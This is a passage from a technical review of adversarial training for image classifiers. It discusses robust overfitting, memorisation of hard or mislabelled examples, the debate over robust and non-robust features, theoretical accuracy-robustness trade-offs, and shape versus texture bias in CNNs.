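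After a catastrophic collapse, the network doesn't cover even the regions around its training pictures, because it is right at the points the training attack reaches but wrong at others nearby. This is compatible with the covering explanation, which depends on the attack finding the worst points. Robust overfitting is harder to reconcile with that explanation, because as training continues, the same attack fails more often on training pictures but succeeds more often on test pictures.

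### Features shared between classes

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, compared the features that networks use at the peak and at the end. A cross-class feature helps to recognise more than one class, as wheels do for cars and trucks. To measure reliance on such features, they attacked the test pictures of each class $i$ and recorded how much each feature in the last layer contributed to that class's score. Averaging over the pictures gives a vector $A_i$. Their measure, class attribution similarity (CAS), adds up the positive cosine similarities between classes:

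$$\text{CAS} = \sum_{i\neq j}\max\!\left(\frac{A_i\cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|_2\,\|A_j\|_2},\,0\right).$$

On CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit, CAS was 16.7 after ten passes through the training data, 25.6 at the peak and 9.0 at the end. The average similarity across the 90 ordered pairs of classes was therefore 0.28 at the peak and 0.10 at the end. Accuracy under attack was 36.9% after ten passes, 47.8% at the peak and 42.5% at the end. After a catastrophic collapse in fast adversarial training, CAS was 2.1.

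Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to the training labels, which give all the probability to one class. A wheel feature separates cars from animals, but it also raises the truck score on pictures of cars. Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by replacing the wheel feature with one that only cars have. This replacement reduces the loss less when the labels are softer, giving other classes some probability. When a second network (a "teacher") supplied such labels, CAS hardly fell after the peak.

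They prove a version of this for a linear model with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. When ε is above some threshold, minimising the adversarial loss sets the weight on the shared features to zero (Theorem 1). Yet raising that weight, up to the weight on the class-specific features, always increases the probability of a correct label under attack (Theorem 2). Both theorems use a loss averaged over the whole data distribution, so they describe a conflict between loss and accuracy rather than memorisation of a finite training set. In this model, dropping the shared features would also minimise the loss on attacked test pictures. But in Rice and colleagues' experiments, the test loss rose during robust overfitting, so something else must contribute.

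Cross-class features don't determine robustness on their own either. The final network was more robust than the network after ten passes, although its CAS was only slightly more than half as high. The measurements still support the feature explanation more than strict covering, because test robustness fell as the network came to use different features, even though it was fitting its training pictures better.

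### How memorising a few pictures can expose many

Wrong labels are the simplest case in which memorising a few training pictures makes many new ones vulnerable. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, prove this for any classifier that fits its training labels perfectly. Suppose $N$ balls of radius ρ, each containing inputs of one class only, together hold at least a share $c_1$ of the data, and each ball holds at least $c_2/N$. Each training label is wrong with probability η. If the number of training examples satisfies

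$$m \ge \frac{N}{\eta\, c_2}\log\frac{N}{\delta},$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an attacker with limit 2ρ can cause an error on at least a share $c_1$ of new inputs. With this many examples, every ball probably contains a mislabelled one. Any two points in a ball are at most 2ρ apart, so the attacker can move a new input in that ball onto the mislabelled example, where the classifier gives the wrong label. With 100 equally likely balls holding all the data, 1% wrong labels and δ = 0.01, about 92,000 training examples are enough to expose every new input. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion: fitting noise can greatly increase the error under attack even when the true model is robust.

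Adversarial training partly resists this kind of memorisation. Sanyal and colleagues gave 15% of MNIST's training pictures random labels. A network trained with clean training fitted all of them, while an adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training pictures, 994 of them from the randomised group. Roughly 8,100 of the about 9,000 pictures in that group have a wrong label, since one random label in ten is right by chance, so the adversarially trained network still fitted most of the wrong labels.

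Correctly labelled pictures can cause similar damage if the network can't represent what makes the label right. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 networks of each of four architectures on CIFAR-10, using six robust training methods with ten random seeds each. They looked for training pictures that all 60 networks of an architecture misclassified at their peak robustness, and found 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2 and 1,559 for a large Wide ResNet. Larger networks can learn many of the pictures that smaller ones can't, so corrupt data can't be the whole cause of these errors.

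Lee and Chung's Theorem 4.7 concerns a two-layer network whose inputs consist of patches. One patch carries a signal and the others contain random noise. In most training examples the signal points in a direction $u$, which the network can detect. In a few "unlearnable" examples it points in a direction $v$, which they force the network's weights to ignore. Training proceeds in two stages.

1. The network learns $u$ early. The loss on the learnable examples becomes small, and they stop driving the updates.
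2. The unlearnable examples still have a high loss. Their noise is the only thing left for the network to fit, and it eventually memorises the noise of at least one of them.

An attacker can then add the memorised noise to a new picture and outweigh its signal. With high probability, the error on new inputs that *do* carry the learnable signal satisfies

$$\Pr\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta) < 0\Big] \ge \tfrac12 - o(1),$$

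where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that vanishes as the dimension $d$ grows. Without unlearnable examples the same error tends to zero. The number of unlearnable examples needed is small, between a constant and a multiple of $\log d$. In simulations of this model, accuracy on attacked training examples reached 100% while accuracy on attacked test examples collapsed. Lee and Chung also replaced up to 20% of the learnable pictures in subsets of CIFAR-10 with unlearnable ones, and the gap between training and test robustness grew with the share they replaced.

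The theorem is weaker evidence against the covering explanation than this result suggests, because the training attack changes only the signal patch while the test attack can change every patch. Training never penalises the network for reacting to the noise that the test attacker exploits, so it doesn't cover the test perturbation set. The theorem does show that learning a robust feature doesn't make a network robust if it also learns something fragile.

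### Hard examples and the size of the perturbation

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ranks the CIFAR-10 training pictures by how often a network misclassifies them during training. Raising the limit on the attack from 0 to 8 brightness levels greatly increased the error on the hardest 10,000 pictures and barely changed it on the easiest 10,000. After the usual cut in the size of the weight updates, accuracy on the attacked hard pictures began to rise and test accuracy under attack began to fall. Both changes were larger at higher limits, while accuracy on the easy pictures stayed the same.

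One experiment tested for memorisation by training one network with the hardest 5,000 pictures and another without them. Accuracy on these pictures under attack was up to 100% for the network trained with them and 0% for the other. Networks still had substantial accuracy on easy pictures that were left out of training. This contrast is partly due to how the pictures were selected, since a picture counts as hard only if networks keep getting it wrong.

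In a second, more informative experiment, networks trained on only the hardest 10,000 pictures reached 77.60% clean accuracy with clean training, close to the 78.46% from the easiest 10,000. With adversarial training, the hard pictures gave 19.92% clean accuracy and 8.68% under attack, the latter below the 10% expected from guessing. The easy pictures gave 61.63% and 39.56%. The hard pictures therefore contain features that work on new pictures, but apparently few that still work under attack.

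Lee and colleagues also prove that adding hard examples lowers robust accuracy in a simplified model. The proof assumes that hard examples have only non-robust features and a "memorisation feature" that withstands attacks in training but not on new inputs. This assumption already contains most of the conclusion, so the theorem adds little to the experiments.

Removing the hardest 10,000 pictures raised test accuracy under a strong attack from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the easiest 10,000 lowered accuracy under attack to 49.71%. The benefit of removing hard pictures is modest and depends on the attack. Removing the hardest tenth raised accuracy by 0.76 points under the strong attack but lowered it by 0.26 points under ordinary PGD. Removing more than about a fifth of the data reduced robustness.

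The hard pictures are a direct test of the covering explanation, because fitting them means fitting more regions. When the network fitted attacked versions of them, its robustness on new pictures fell. This kind of memorisation therefore can't be the source of robustness on new pictures, at least on average over the test set.

### Rare but valid examples

An average over the test set could hide an exception for rare subtypes within a class, such as an unusual kind of cat with only one or two training pictures. A network may be unable to tell such a picture from a mislabelled one, yet similar pictures can occur in the test set. The network can then classify those test pictures correctly only by memorising the training picture, and the same may be true when they are attacked.

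Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarial training fails to memorise some rare training pictures. They measured self-influence, which is how much including a picture in training raises the chance that the network classifies it correctly. Training pictures that only the adversarially trained network misclassified had higher self-influence than average. In several cases, that network also misclassified a nearly identical test picture, although a clean-trained network classified both correctly. This explains part of the loss of clean accuracy, but it doesn't show whether memorising the rare pictures would have made their test counterparts robust.

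*Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a direct test on CIFAR-100, using training pictures with a memorisation score above 0.15 and test pictures whose classification depends on them by more than the same margin. After 200 passes of PGD training, two networks classified almost all the selected training pictures correctly. Under attack, one still classified about 80% of them correctly and the other about 100%. Memorisation gradually raised clean accuracy on the matching test pictures to nearly 40%, but hardly improved their accuracy under attack. Fitting some atypical pictures even does harm, and a survey, *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), suggests this may be because they share features with a wrong class.

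Near-duplicates could still be an exception. Suppose a network correctly classifies every picture within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 from a training picture. It will then also correctly classify any test picture within 4/255 of that training picture, even after a further change of up to 4/255 per pixel, without having to generalise from features. The CIFAR-100 result suggests that few test pictures are this close to the memorised pictures they depend on.

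When Lee and colleagues kept the hard pictures but softened their labels in proportion to difficulty, accuracy under the strong attack rose from 51.80% to 54.03%, more than removing them did, and clean accuracy stayed at about 87%. Much of the damage therefore comes from training the network to be certain about these pictures, and the evidence does not imply that training should drop rare and difficult ones.

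## Does it work by discarding useful but fragile features?

If memorising individual pictures doesn't make a network robust on new ones, the robustness must come from something training and test pictures share. The feature explanation is right only if natural pictures contain properties that are useful but easy to reverse, networks trained on clean pictures rely on them, and adversarial training reduces that reliance.

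### Measuring usefulness and fragility

Ilyas and colleagues also define measures of how useful and how robust a feature is. A feature is ρ-useful if its correlation with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$, is at least ρ. It is γ-robustly useful if its correlation under the worst allowed perturbations, $\mathbb{E}[\inf_{\delta\in S} y f(x+\delta)]$, is at least γ. A non-robust feature has a clearly positive correlation with the label, but the correlation becomes negative under the worst allowed perturbations.

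We can calculate both numbers for the earlier linear example, which has one strong input value and 3,071 faint ones. The strong value matches the label 90% of the time, so its usefulness is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.80$, and an attack with ε = 8/255 lowers this only to 0.74. The average of the faint values has a higher usefulness, 0.91, but the same attack lowers it to −0.52.

### Clean training on rebuilt pictures

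If fragile features make networks vulnerable, then removing them from the training pictures should allow clean training to produce a robust network. Nobody knows how to edit such features directly, so in 2019 Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. For each CIFAR-10 training picture $x$, they did the following:

1. They recorded $g(x)$, the activations in the last layer before the robust network's output.
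2. They picked another training picture at random, without regard to the label of $x$.
3. They changed its pixels by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, to bring its activations as close as possible to $g(x)$.
4. They gave the resulting picture the label of $x$.

Ilyas and colleagues assumed that features the robust network ignores keep roughly the values they had in the random picture, so they no longer predict the label. They then trained new networks on the rebuilt pictures without attacks and tested them on ordinary test pictures with ℓ2 attacks.

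| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, ε = 0.25 | Under attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Clean, pictures rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Clean, pictures rebuilt from a clean-trained network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

PGD attacks of up to 2,500 steps lowered the robustness of the network trained on rebuilt pictures by at most two points. New networks with a different architecture gave the same results, so the pictures weren't simply encoding the first network's weights.

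Strict covering doesn't predict this, because the second round of training didn't set labels for attacked pictures. But training on the rebuilt pictures gave only 58% of the robustness of adversarial training at ε = 0.25 and 31% at ε = 0.5. Part of the shortfall comes from the difference between rebuilt and ordinary pictures, since accuracy under the weaker attack was 62.49% on rebuilt test pictures and 48.27% on ordinary ones. The rest could come from imperfect filtering, or from some effect of adversarial training unrelated to the choice of features. The filter was itself produced by adversarial training, so the experiment shows that one network's features can make another network robust, but not how the first network acquired them.

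### Learning from wrongly labelled pictures

A second experiment tested whether adversarial perturbations contain features that help classify new pictures. Ilyas and colleagues assigned each training picture a target class and used 100 steps of PGD, with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, to make a clean-trained network classify the picture as the target. They then relabelled the picture as the target class, so a picture of a cat might become an almost identical picture labelled "deer". Finally, they trained a new network only on these relabelled pictures.

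When Ilyas and colleagues chose the target classes at random, the new network classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, accuracy was 87.9%. This suggests that the perturbations did not just exploit quirks of the first network, because such quirks would not have helped the new network classify ordinary pictures.

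Random targets still allow robust features to contribute to accuracy. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that these features could account for at least 23.5 points of 88% accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain how this can happen in the original team's reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*. With random labels, a robust feature starts out uncorrelated with the label, but even a slight push towards the target class creates a small correlation that a network can learn.

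The other version of the experiment closes this loophole by always moving the label to the next class in the list. Every robust feature then predicts the wrong label, and a small perturbation can't reverse it. A network that learned from what people can see would label cats as deer and get almost every ordinary test picture wrong. The new network classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly and gave only 16.2% the shifted label. When the perturbations came from an attack on a robust network instead, the new network classified only 5.8% correctly and gave 65.5% the shifted label. Perturbations made against the robust network evidently contained few fragile features for the new network to learn.

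The experiment may also explain transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one network to fool others. Networks trained on the same kind of data would pick up the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted pictures, and those that learned more from them were more vulnerable to adversarial examples made for the original network.

### Adversarial examples that carry no feature

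The main objection is that a different attack finds adversarial examples with nothing in them to learn. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, trained ten further networks $f_i$ for the same task and searched for a perturbation that fools the network $f$ but none of the others. For a picture with true label $y$ and target class $t$, his attack minimises

$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big].$$

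The first term pushes $f$ towards the target. The second term penalises any change that also misleads the other networks, which should remove features the networks share. Nakkiran tested both attacks on CIFAR-10 and repeated the shifted-label experiment with each. The last two columns of the table give the shares of ordinary test pictures that the newly trained network assigned the correct label and the shifted label, respectively.

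| Attack | Fools $f$ | Fools a new network | Correct label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 limit 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 limit 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His perturbations almost always fooled the network they were made for but hardly ever fooled another one. A network trained on the perturbed images learned their visible content rather than the perturbations.

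Nakkiran also built a task that he argues has no fragile features. Each picture is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9. But after a network had fitted 99.9% of 10,000 training pictures, a change of 0.01 could flip its answer on almost every test picture. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels, as in the theorem of Sanyal and colleagues.

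Engstrom and colleagues reply that they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing bugs from a network will not remove its vulnerability. They add that Nakkiran's perturbations, which neither transfer nor teach a new network anything useful, support the link between features and transfer. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) says that even commentators who were sceptical at first ended up replicating and extending the original findings. This is fair for the existence of useful fragile features, but Nakkiran's ℓ∞ results weaken the claim that networks prefer them. With ordinary PGD, his new network gave the shifted label more often than the correct one, whereas the correct label was far more common in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues.

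Nakkiran also calls the formal definition vacuous, because for every robust feature one can construct a non-robust feature that has the same values on all natural data and differs only on other inputs. Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definition is too loose, but argue that the shifted-label experiment rules out such artificial cases. Attacking such a feature would flip only its useless part. The useful part would stay attached to the wrong label, so the new network would fail on ordinary test pictures.

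The reply doesn't show that adversarial training only discards fragile features. The task with black and white pictures has no such features, so any robustness from adversarial training there would have to come from something else, such as a smoother fit around the mislabelled pictures.

### Why robustness can cost clean accuracy

If fragile features are useful, giving them up should have a price. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that it does in a model much like the earlier linear example, with one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

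$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}, \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

Let $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$. The strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches it only 51.2% of the time, but the average of all the weak features has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of $2\eta = 0.06$ can move each weak feature's mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. The weak features then have the same distribution as those of the other class, and the sign of their average matches the label only 0.1% of the time. This attack barely changes the strong feature, whose value is 1 or −1.

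Theorem 2.1 applies to every possible classifier on this data, however much data it has learned from. If its clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then its robust accuracy against an attacker with $\varepsilon \ge 2\eta$ is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

The proof depends on inputs where the strong feature points to one class and the weak features to the other. On clean data, these conflicts make up 5% of inputs, and the weak features are right in all of them. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on only 1% of inputs, so it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of the conflicts. The attack reverses the weak features on every input, which creates conflicts on 95% of inputs, with the strong feature right in all of them. The classifier can't distinguish these from the clean conflicts, so it still follows the strong feature at most a fifth of the time, and its robust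 accuracy is at most $0.95 \times 0.2 = 19\%$. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can reach at most 76% robust accuracy, and one that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both clean and attacked data.

Theorem 2.2 shows that the training objective determines which of these classifiers results. For $\eta \ge 4/\sqrt d$ and $p \le 0.975$, a linear classifier that minimises a standard margin loss has more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the adversarial version of the loss sets every weak feature's weight to zero, which makes clean and robust accuracy both equal to $p$.

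Tsipras and colleagues found similar behaviour in a linear classifier that tells handwritten 5s from 7s. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold. Training on unperturbed images with only the most strongly correlated pixels gave even better robustness than adversarial training on all pixels, so discarding weak features was enough to produce robustness in this case. But a single pixel is a much simpler feature than the features a deep network computes.

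A related model by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that "discarding" may be too strong a word. In it, the two classes are Gaussian clouds with means $\pm\mu$ and the same covariance matrix Σ, and the classifier weights the input by $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. It therefore relies heavily on directions in which the data vary little. For a small enough ℓ2 limit, and in a slightly relaxed version of the problem, training against the worst perturbation leaves the mean unchanged but replaces Σ by

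$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma + \tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where $1/\lambda$ shrinks to zero with ε. Suppose $1/\lambda = 0.1$ and compare a direction of variance 0.01 with one of variance 1. With equal means, clean training weights the first direction 100 times as heavily as the second. After robust training the ratio is about 9. The classifier still uses the fragile direction, but much less.

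### When the trade-off does not follow

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues requires a strong feature that is sometimes wrong. If that feature were always right ($p = 1$), a classifier could use it alone and be perfectly accurate with or without an attack. The theorem also requires an attacker who can reverse the weak features. If ε were 0.01 instead of 0.06 in the example above, the average of the weak features would still be right 97.7% of the time under attack, so a classifier could keep its 99.9% clean accuracy and be more robust than one that used only the strong feature.

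Even when clean training produces a fragile classifier, an accurate and robust one may exist. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which many boundaries separate the classes perfectly. Clean training produces a boundary that relies on a fragile feature, while adversarial training produces one with perfect clean and robust accuracy. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* measured wide separation between classes in image datasets, so real images may resemble this example more than the Gaussian model. If so, the loss of clean accuracy on such datasets comes from how networks learn rather than from the data.

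The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy also depends on the amount of data. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on only a small part of MNIST, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, much as extra training examples might. With the full training set, the effect depended on the limit. On MNIST, adversarial training at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 gave 99.36% clean accuracy, against 99.31% for clean training, while a limit of 0.3 lowered it to 97.37%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 92.20% to 89.64% at a limit of 2/255 and to 79.57% at 8/255. Adding clean pictures to each batch at 8/255 raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but lowered accuracy under attack from 41.93% to 37.56%.

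### Why gradient descent picks the fragile features first

The theorems above describe the classifier that minimises a loss, not whether training a neural network finds it. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, follow gradient descent itself in a network with two layers. Their inputs imitate pictures made of $P$ patches, and each class $y$ has a robust feature $u_y$ and a non-robust feature $v_y$. Each patch contains one of the two, plus Gaussian noise $\xi_p$:

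$$x_p = \alpha_p u_y + \xi_p \quad\text{or}\quad x_p = \beta_p v_y + \xi_p.$$

The robust feature is strong but sparse, like a cat's ear that fills one patch, while the non-robust feature is faint but dense, like a texture across all the other patches. Every $\alpha_p$ is much larger than every $\beta_p$, but the sum of the $\alpha_p^3$ over the robust patches is much smaller than the sum of the $\beta_p^3$ over the others. In Li and Li's simulation, one patch has $\alpha = 2$ and fifteen patches have $\beta = 1$, so the sums are 8 and 15.

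The network scores each class by applying all of that class's neurons to every patch and summing the outputs. The activation function grows as the cube of its input near zero and is linear for larger inputs. Two kinds of solution fit clean data almost perfectly. In one, the weights for each class point along its robust feature, and the network is also robust. In the other, they point along the non-robust feature, and almost every input is vulnerable to attack.

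Which one does training reach? Li and Li write the weights of each neuron for class $i$ as roughly $A u_i + B v_i$, where $A$ and $B$ start out small and random. Early in clean training, one update changes them by

$$A \leftarrow A + c\,A^2\sum_{\text{robust}} \alpha_p^3, \qquad B \leftarrow B + c\,B^2\sum_{\text{non-robust}} \beta_p^3,$$

where $c$ is a small constant. The squares come from the activation function, whose slope is small for features that the network hardly detects yet. They also turn a modest lead into a decisive one. If $A$ and $B$ start out equal and the sums are 8 and 15, then $A$ has only about doubled by the time the formula makes $B$ grow without limit. In the actual network $B$ stops growing when the network fits the training data. The loss is then close to zero, the gradient nearly vanishes, and the robust feature stays largely unlearned.

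Theorem 4.3 shows that a network trained on clean data makes almost no errors on new clean inputs but misclassifies almost all attacked ones. The attack replaces the non-robust feature of the true class with that of another class. It doesn't depend on the network, so it would fool any network trained this way, which is consistent with how attacks transfer between real networks.

### How the attack changes the gradient

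In the adversarial training that Li and Li analyse, the attack takes a single large gradient step to lower the score of the correct class and caps the change to each input value at ε. The limit is greater than every $\beta_p$ but much smaller than every $\alpha_p$. An attack can therefore erase the non-robust feature but only weaken the robust one. The update for $B$ becomes

$$B \leftarrow B + c\,B^2\sum_{\text{non-robust}} \beta_p^3\Big(1-\min\Big\{\frac{\varepsilon}{\beta_p},\; s\sum B^3\Big\}\Big)^3,$$

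and the update for $A$ has the same form with $\alpha_p$. Here $s$ is proportional to the size of the attack step, up to logarithmic factors, and the inner sum runs over the neurons of the class. The minimum measures what share of the feature the attack removes.

Training then goes through two phases.

1. At first $A$ and $B$ are so small that the attack has almost no gradient to follow. The minimum is close to zero, and the network starts to learn the non-robust feature, as in clean training.
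2. Once $\sum B^3$ reaches about $1/s$, the attack removes the whole non-robust feature from each training input. The bracket falls to zero and $B$ stops growing. The scores are still small at this point, so the loss remains high and training continues. The bracket for the robust feature never falls below $1-\varepsilon/\alpha_p$, so $A$ keeps growing and eventually far exceeds $B$.

In the simulation ε is 1.2, so the attack leaves at least 40% of the robust feature. The feature's sum of cubes drops from 8 to no less than $8 \times 0.4^3 \approx 0.5$. At that lower bound the network learns the robust feature slowly, but its rate of learning for the non-robust feature is zero.

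According to Theorem 4.4, with high probability over the training data, the final network correctly classifies every training input under every allowed perturbation. It also does so for almost all new inputs:

$$\Pr\Big[\text{some } \Delta \text{ with } \|\Delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon \text{ changes the prediction to a wrong one}\Big] = o(1),$$

where $o(1)$ vanishes as the patch dimension $d$ grows. This is a statement about true robust accuracy and not only about the attack used in training. Clean accuracy doesn't suffer, because every input contains a robust feature that is always right, unlike the strong feature of Tsipras and colleagues.

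According to the theorem, the network stops learning the non-robust feature early, then learns the robust one until the robust one dominates. The theorem doesn't show that the network unlearns the non-robust feature. In Allen-Zhu and Li's account, feature purification, training cleans up each feature rather than choosing between features.

Much of the result depends on the assumptions. Li and Li assume which features are robust and prove that training selects them. They also assume that all features are perpendicular to one another, that no patch contains two of them, and that the attacker's limit falls between the two strengths. Their model does not reproduce two known failures of adversarial training. Catastrophic overfitting does not occur, even though the attack is single-step, and robust error on new inputs tends to zero with no sign of robust overfitting.

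### Do real networks follow this pattern?

In the first phase of the simulation, clean accuracy became perfect while robust accuracy stayed at zero. In the second, which began after about 150 of 1,000 passes, robust accuracy rose as the network learned the robust feature.

For real images, Li and Li used Ilyas and colleagues' method of rebuilding datasets. They rebuilt each dataset from the features of a network trained on clean images to test for non-robust features, and again from those of an adversarially trained network to test for robust ones. The table gives each network's accuracy on both versions, alongside its ordinary test results.

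| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Non-robust features | Robust features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 99.56% | 0.04% | 88.11% | 44.61% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 99.41% | 94.43% | 39.49% | 69.19% |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 95.74% | 0.00% | 91.79% | 61.26% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 86.28% | 45.13% | 10.88% | 67.88% |
| SVHN, clean | 96.84% | 0.16% | 73.91% | 65.38% |
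| SVHN, adversarial | 91.99% | 58.55% | 35.50% | 77.04% |

Both shifts were in the predicted direction on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the non-robust version fell almost to the 10% expected from guessing, but accuracy on the robust version rose by less than seven points. The clean-trained network had already learned much of what it needed for the robust version, which doesn't follow from the theorem. On this dataset, adversarial training seems to suppress fragile features more than it adds robust ones. The test is somewhat circular, though, because "non-robust features" here means whatever features a clean-trained network uses.

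In a separate test, Li and Li designed perturbations without access to the network under attack. They changed pictures of dogs, within 8/255, so that a reference network's features resembled those of a cat. When the reference network had clean training, 80.36% of the changed pictures were classified as cats by another clean-trained network, but only 15.16% by an adversarially trained one. When the reference network was adversarially trained, the figures were 9.58% and 26.00%, respectively. The adversarially trained network was thus more vulnerable to changes in robust features than to changes in fragile ones, as one would expect if it had come to rely on the robust features.

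## Do adversarially trained networks recognise objects by shape?

Li and Li's experiments don't identify the robust features in a picture. A popular answer is shape. On this view, clean training makes a network rely on surface textures such as fur, which small changes can disrupt, and adversarial training shifts it towards outlines, which are harder to disrupt.

### Setting shape against texture

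Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues introduced the usual test, cue conflict, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They studied convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across a picture and combine the results in later layers. The networks were trained without adversarial examples on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

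Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, in 16 broad classes. They then used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 combined pictures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

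Shape bias is the percentage of answers that match the shape in an image, out of all answers that match either its shape or its texture. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Clean training may favour texture because texture is nearly enough for the task. A network that can only combine evidence from 9 × 9 pixel windows included the right ImageNet class in its top five predictions 70.0% of the time, against 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. After training on these pictures, the small-window network had a top-five accuracy of only 10.0% on repainted test pictures, while the ResNet-50 had 79.0%.

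### Removing texture and removing shape

In 2019 Zhang and Zhu asked whether adversarial training reduces the texture bias. They trained eleven versions of ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, on each of three datasets (CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and Caltech-256). They trained nine versions adversarially, seven with PGD at various ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits and two with FGM. They trained the other two on clean images, and one of these was the underfitted control, with clean accuracy close to that of the adversarially trained networks. On Tiny ImageNet and Caltech-256, all versions started from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

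They tested the networks on three kinds of altered pictures, none of which appeared in training:

- Stylised pictures have the texture of a random painting but keep the object's overall shape.
- Saturated pictures have pixel values close to 0 or 1, which removes much of the texture and keeps the contours.
- Shuffled pictures consist of square patches in random order, which keeps local texture and breaks up the shape.

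For saturation at level $p$, each pixel value $v$ between 0 and 1 becomes

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(2v-1)\,|2v-1|^{2/p} + \tfrac12.$$

At $p = 2$ values stay the same. A value of 0.6 becomes 0.83 at $p = 8$ and almost 1 at $p = 1024$.

The table gives some of the results, with $p = 1024$ for saturation and a 2 × 2 grid for shuffling. Accuracy under PGD is measured against ℓ∞ attacks with a limit of 8/255. The last three columns include only pictures that the same network classified correctly before they were altered.

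| Dataset and training | Under PGD | Stylised | Saturated | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, clean | 0.01% | 7.25% | 1.93% | 66.73% |
| Tiny ImageNet, underfitted | 0.01% | 7.16% | 2.65% | 59.22% |
| Tiny ImageNet, PGD at 1/255 | 0.18% | 18.31% | 10.81% | 60.19% |
| Tiny ImageNet, PGD at 8/255 | 14.25% | 18.81% | 33.96% | 41.08% |
| Tiny ImageNet, FGM at 8/255 | 0.01% | 15.07% | 5.82% | 57.42% |
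| Caltech-256, clean | 0% | 16.83% | 20.03% | 84.76% |
| Caltech-256, underfitted | 0% | 9.75% | 23.08% | 75.59% |
| Caltech-256, PGD at 1/255 | 1.70% | 22.07% | 34.80% | 78.11% |
| Caltech-256, PGD at 8/255 | 31.16% | 19.75% | 51.91% | 58.13% |
| Caltech-256, FGM at 8/255 | 20.02% | 21.23% | 43.42% | 64.48% |

On stylised Tiny ImageNet, all nine adversarially trained networks scored between 15% and 21%, at least twice the clean-trained network's score. The underfitted control did no better than the clean-trained network, so lower clean accuracy doesn't produce the gain. The gain was much smaller on stylised Caltech-256, where the adversarially trained networks scored between 19.75% and 22.53% and the clean-trained network scored 16.83%.

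Each network's score covers a different set of pictures, so comparing the scores can be misleading. Multiplying a score by the network's clean accuracy gives the share of all test pictures that the network classified correctly both before and after the alteration. On stylised Tiny ImageNet this share is about 5% for the clean-trained network and 10% for the one trained with PGD at 8/255, so the adversarially trained network still does better. On Caltech-256 the clean-trained network does slightly better, with 14.0% against 13.1%, but the network trained at 1/255 does better than both, with 17.5%.

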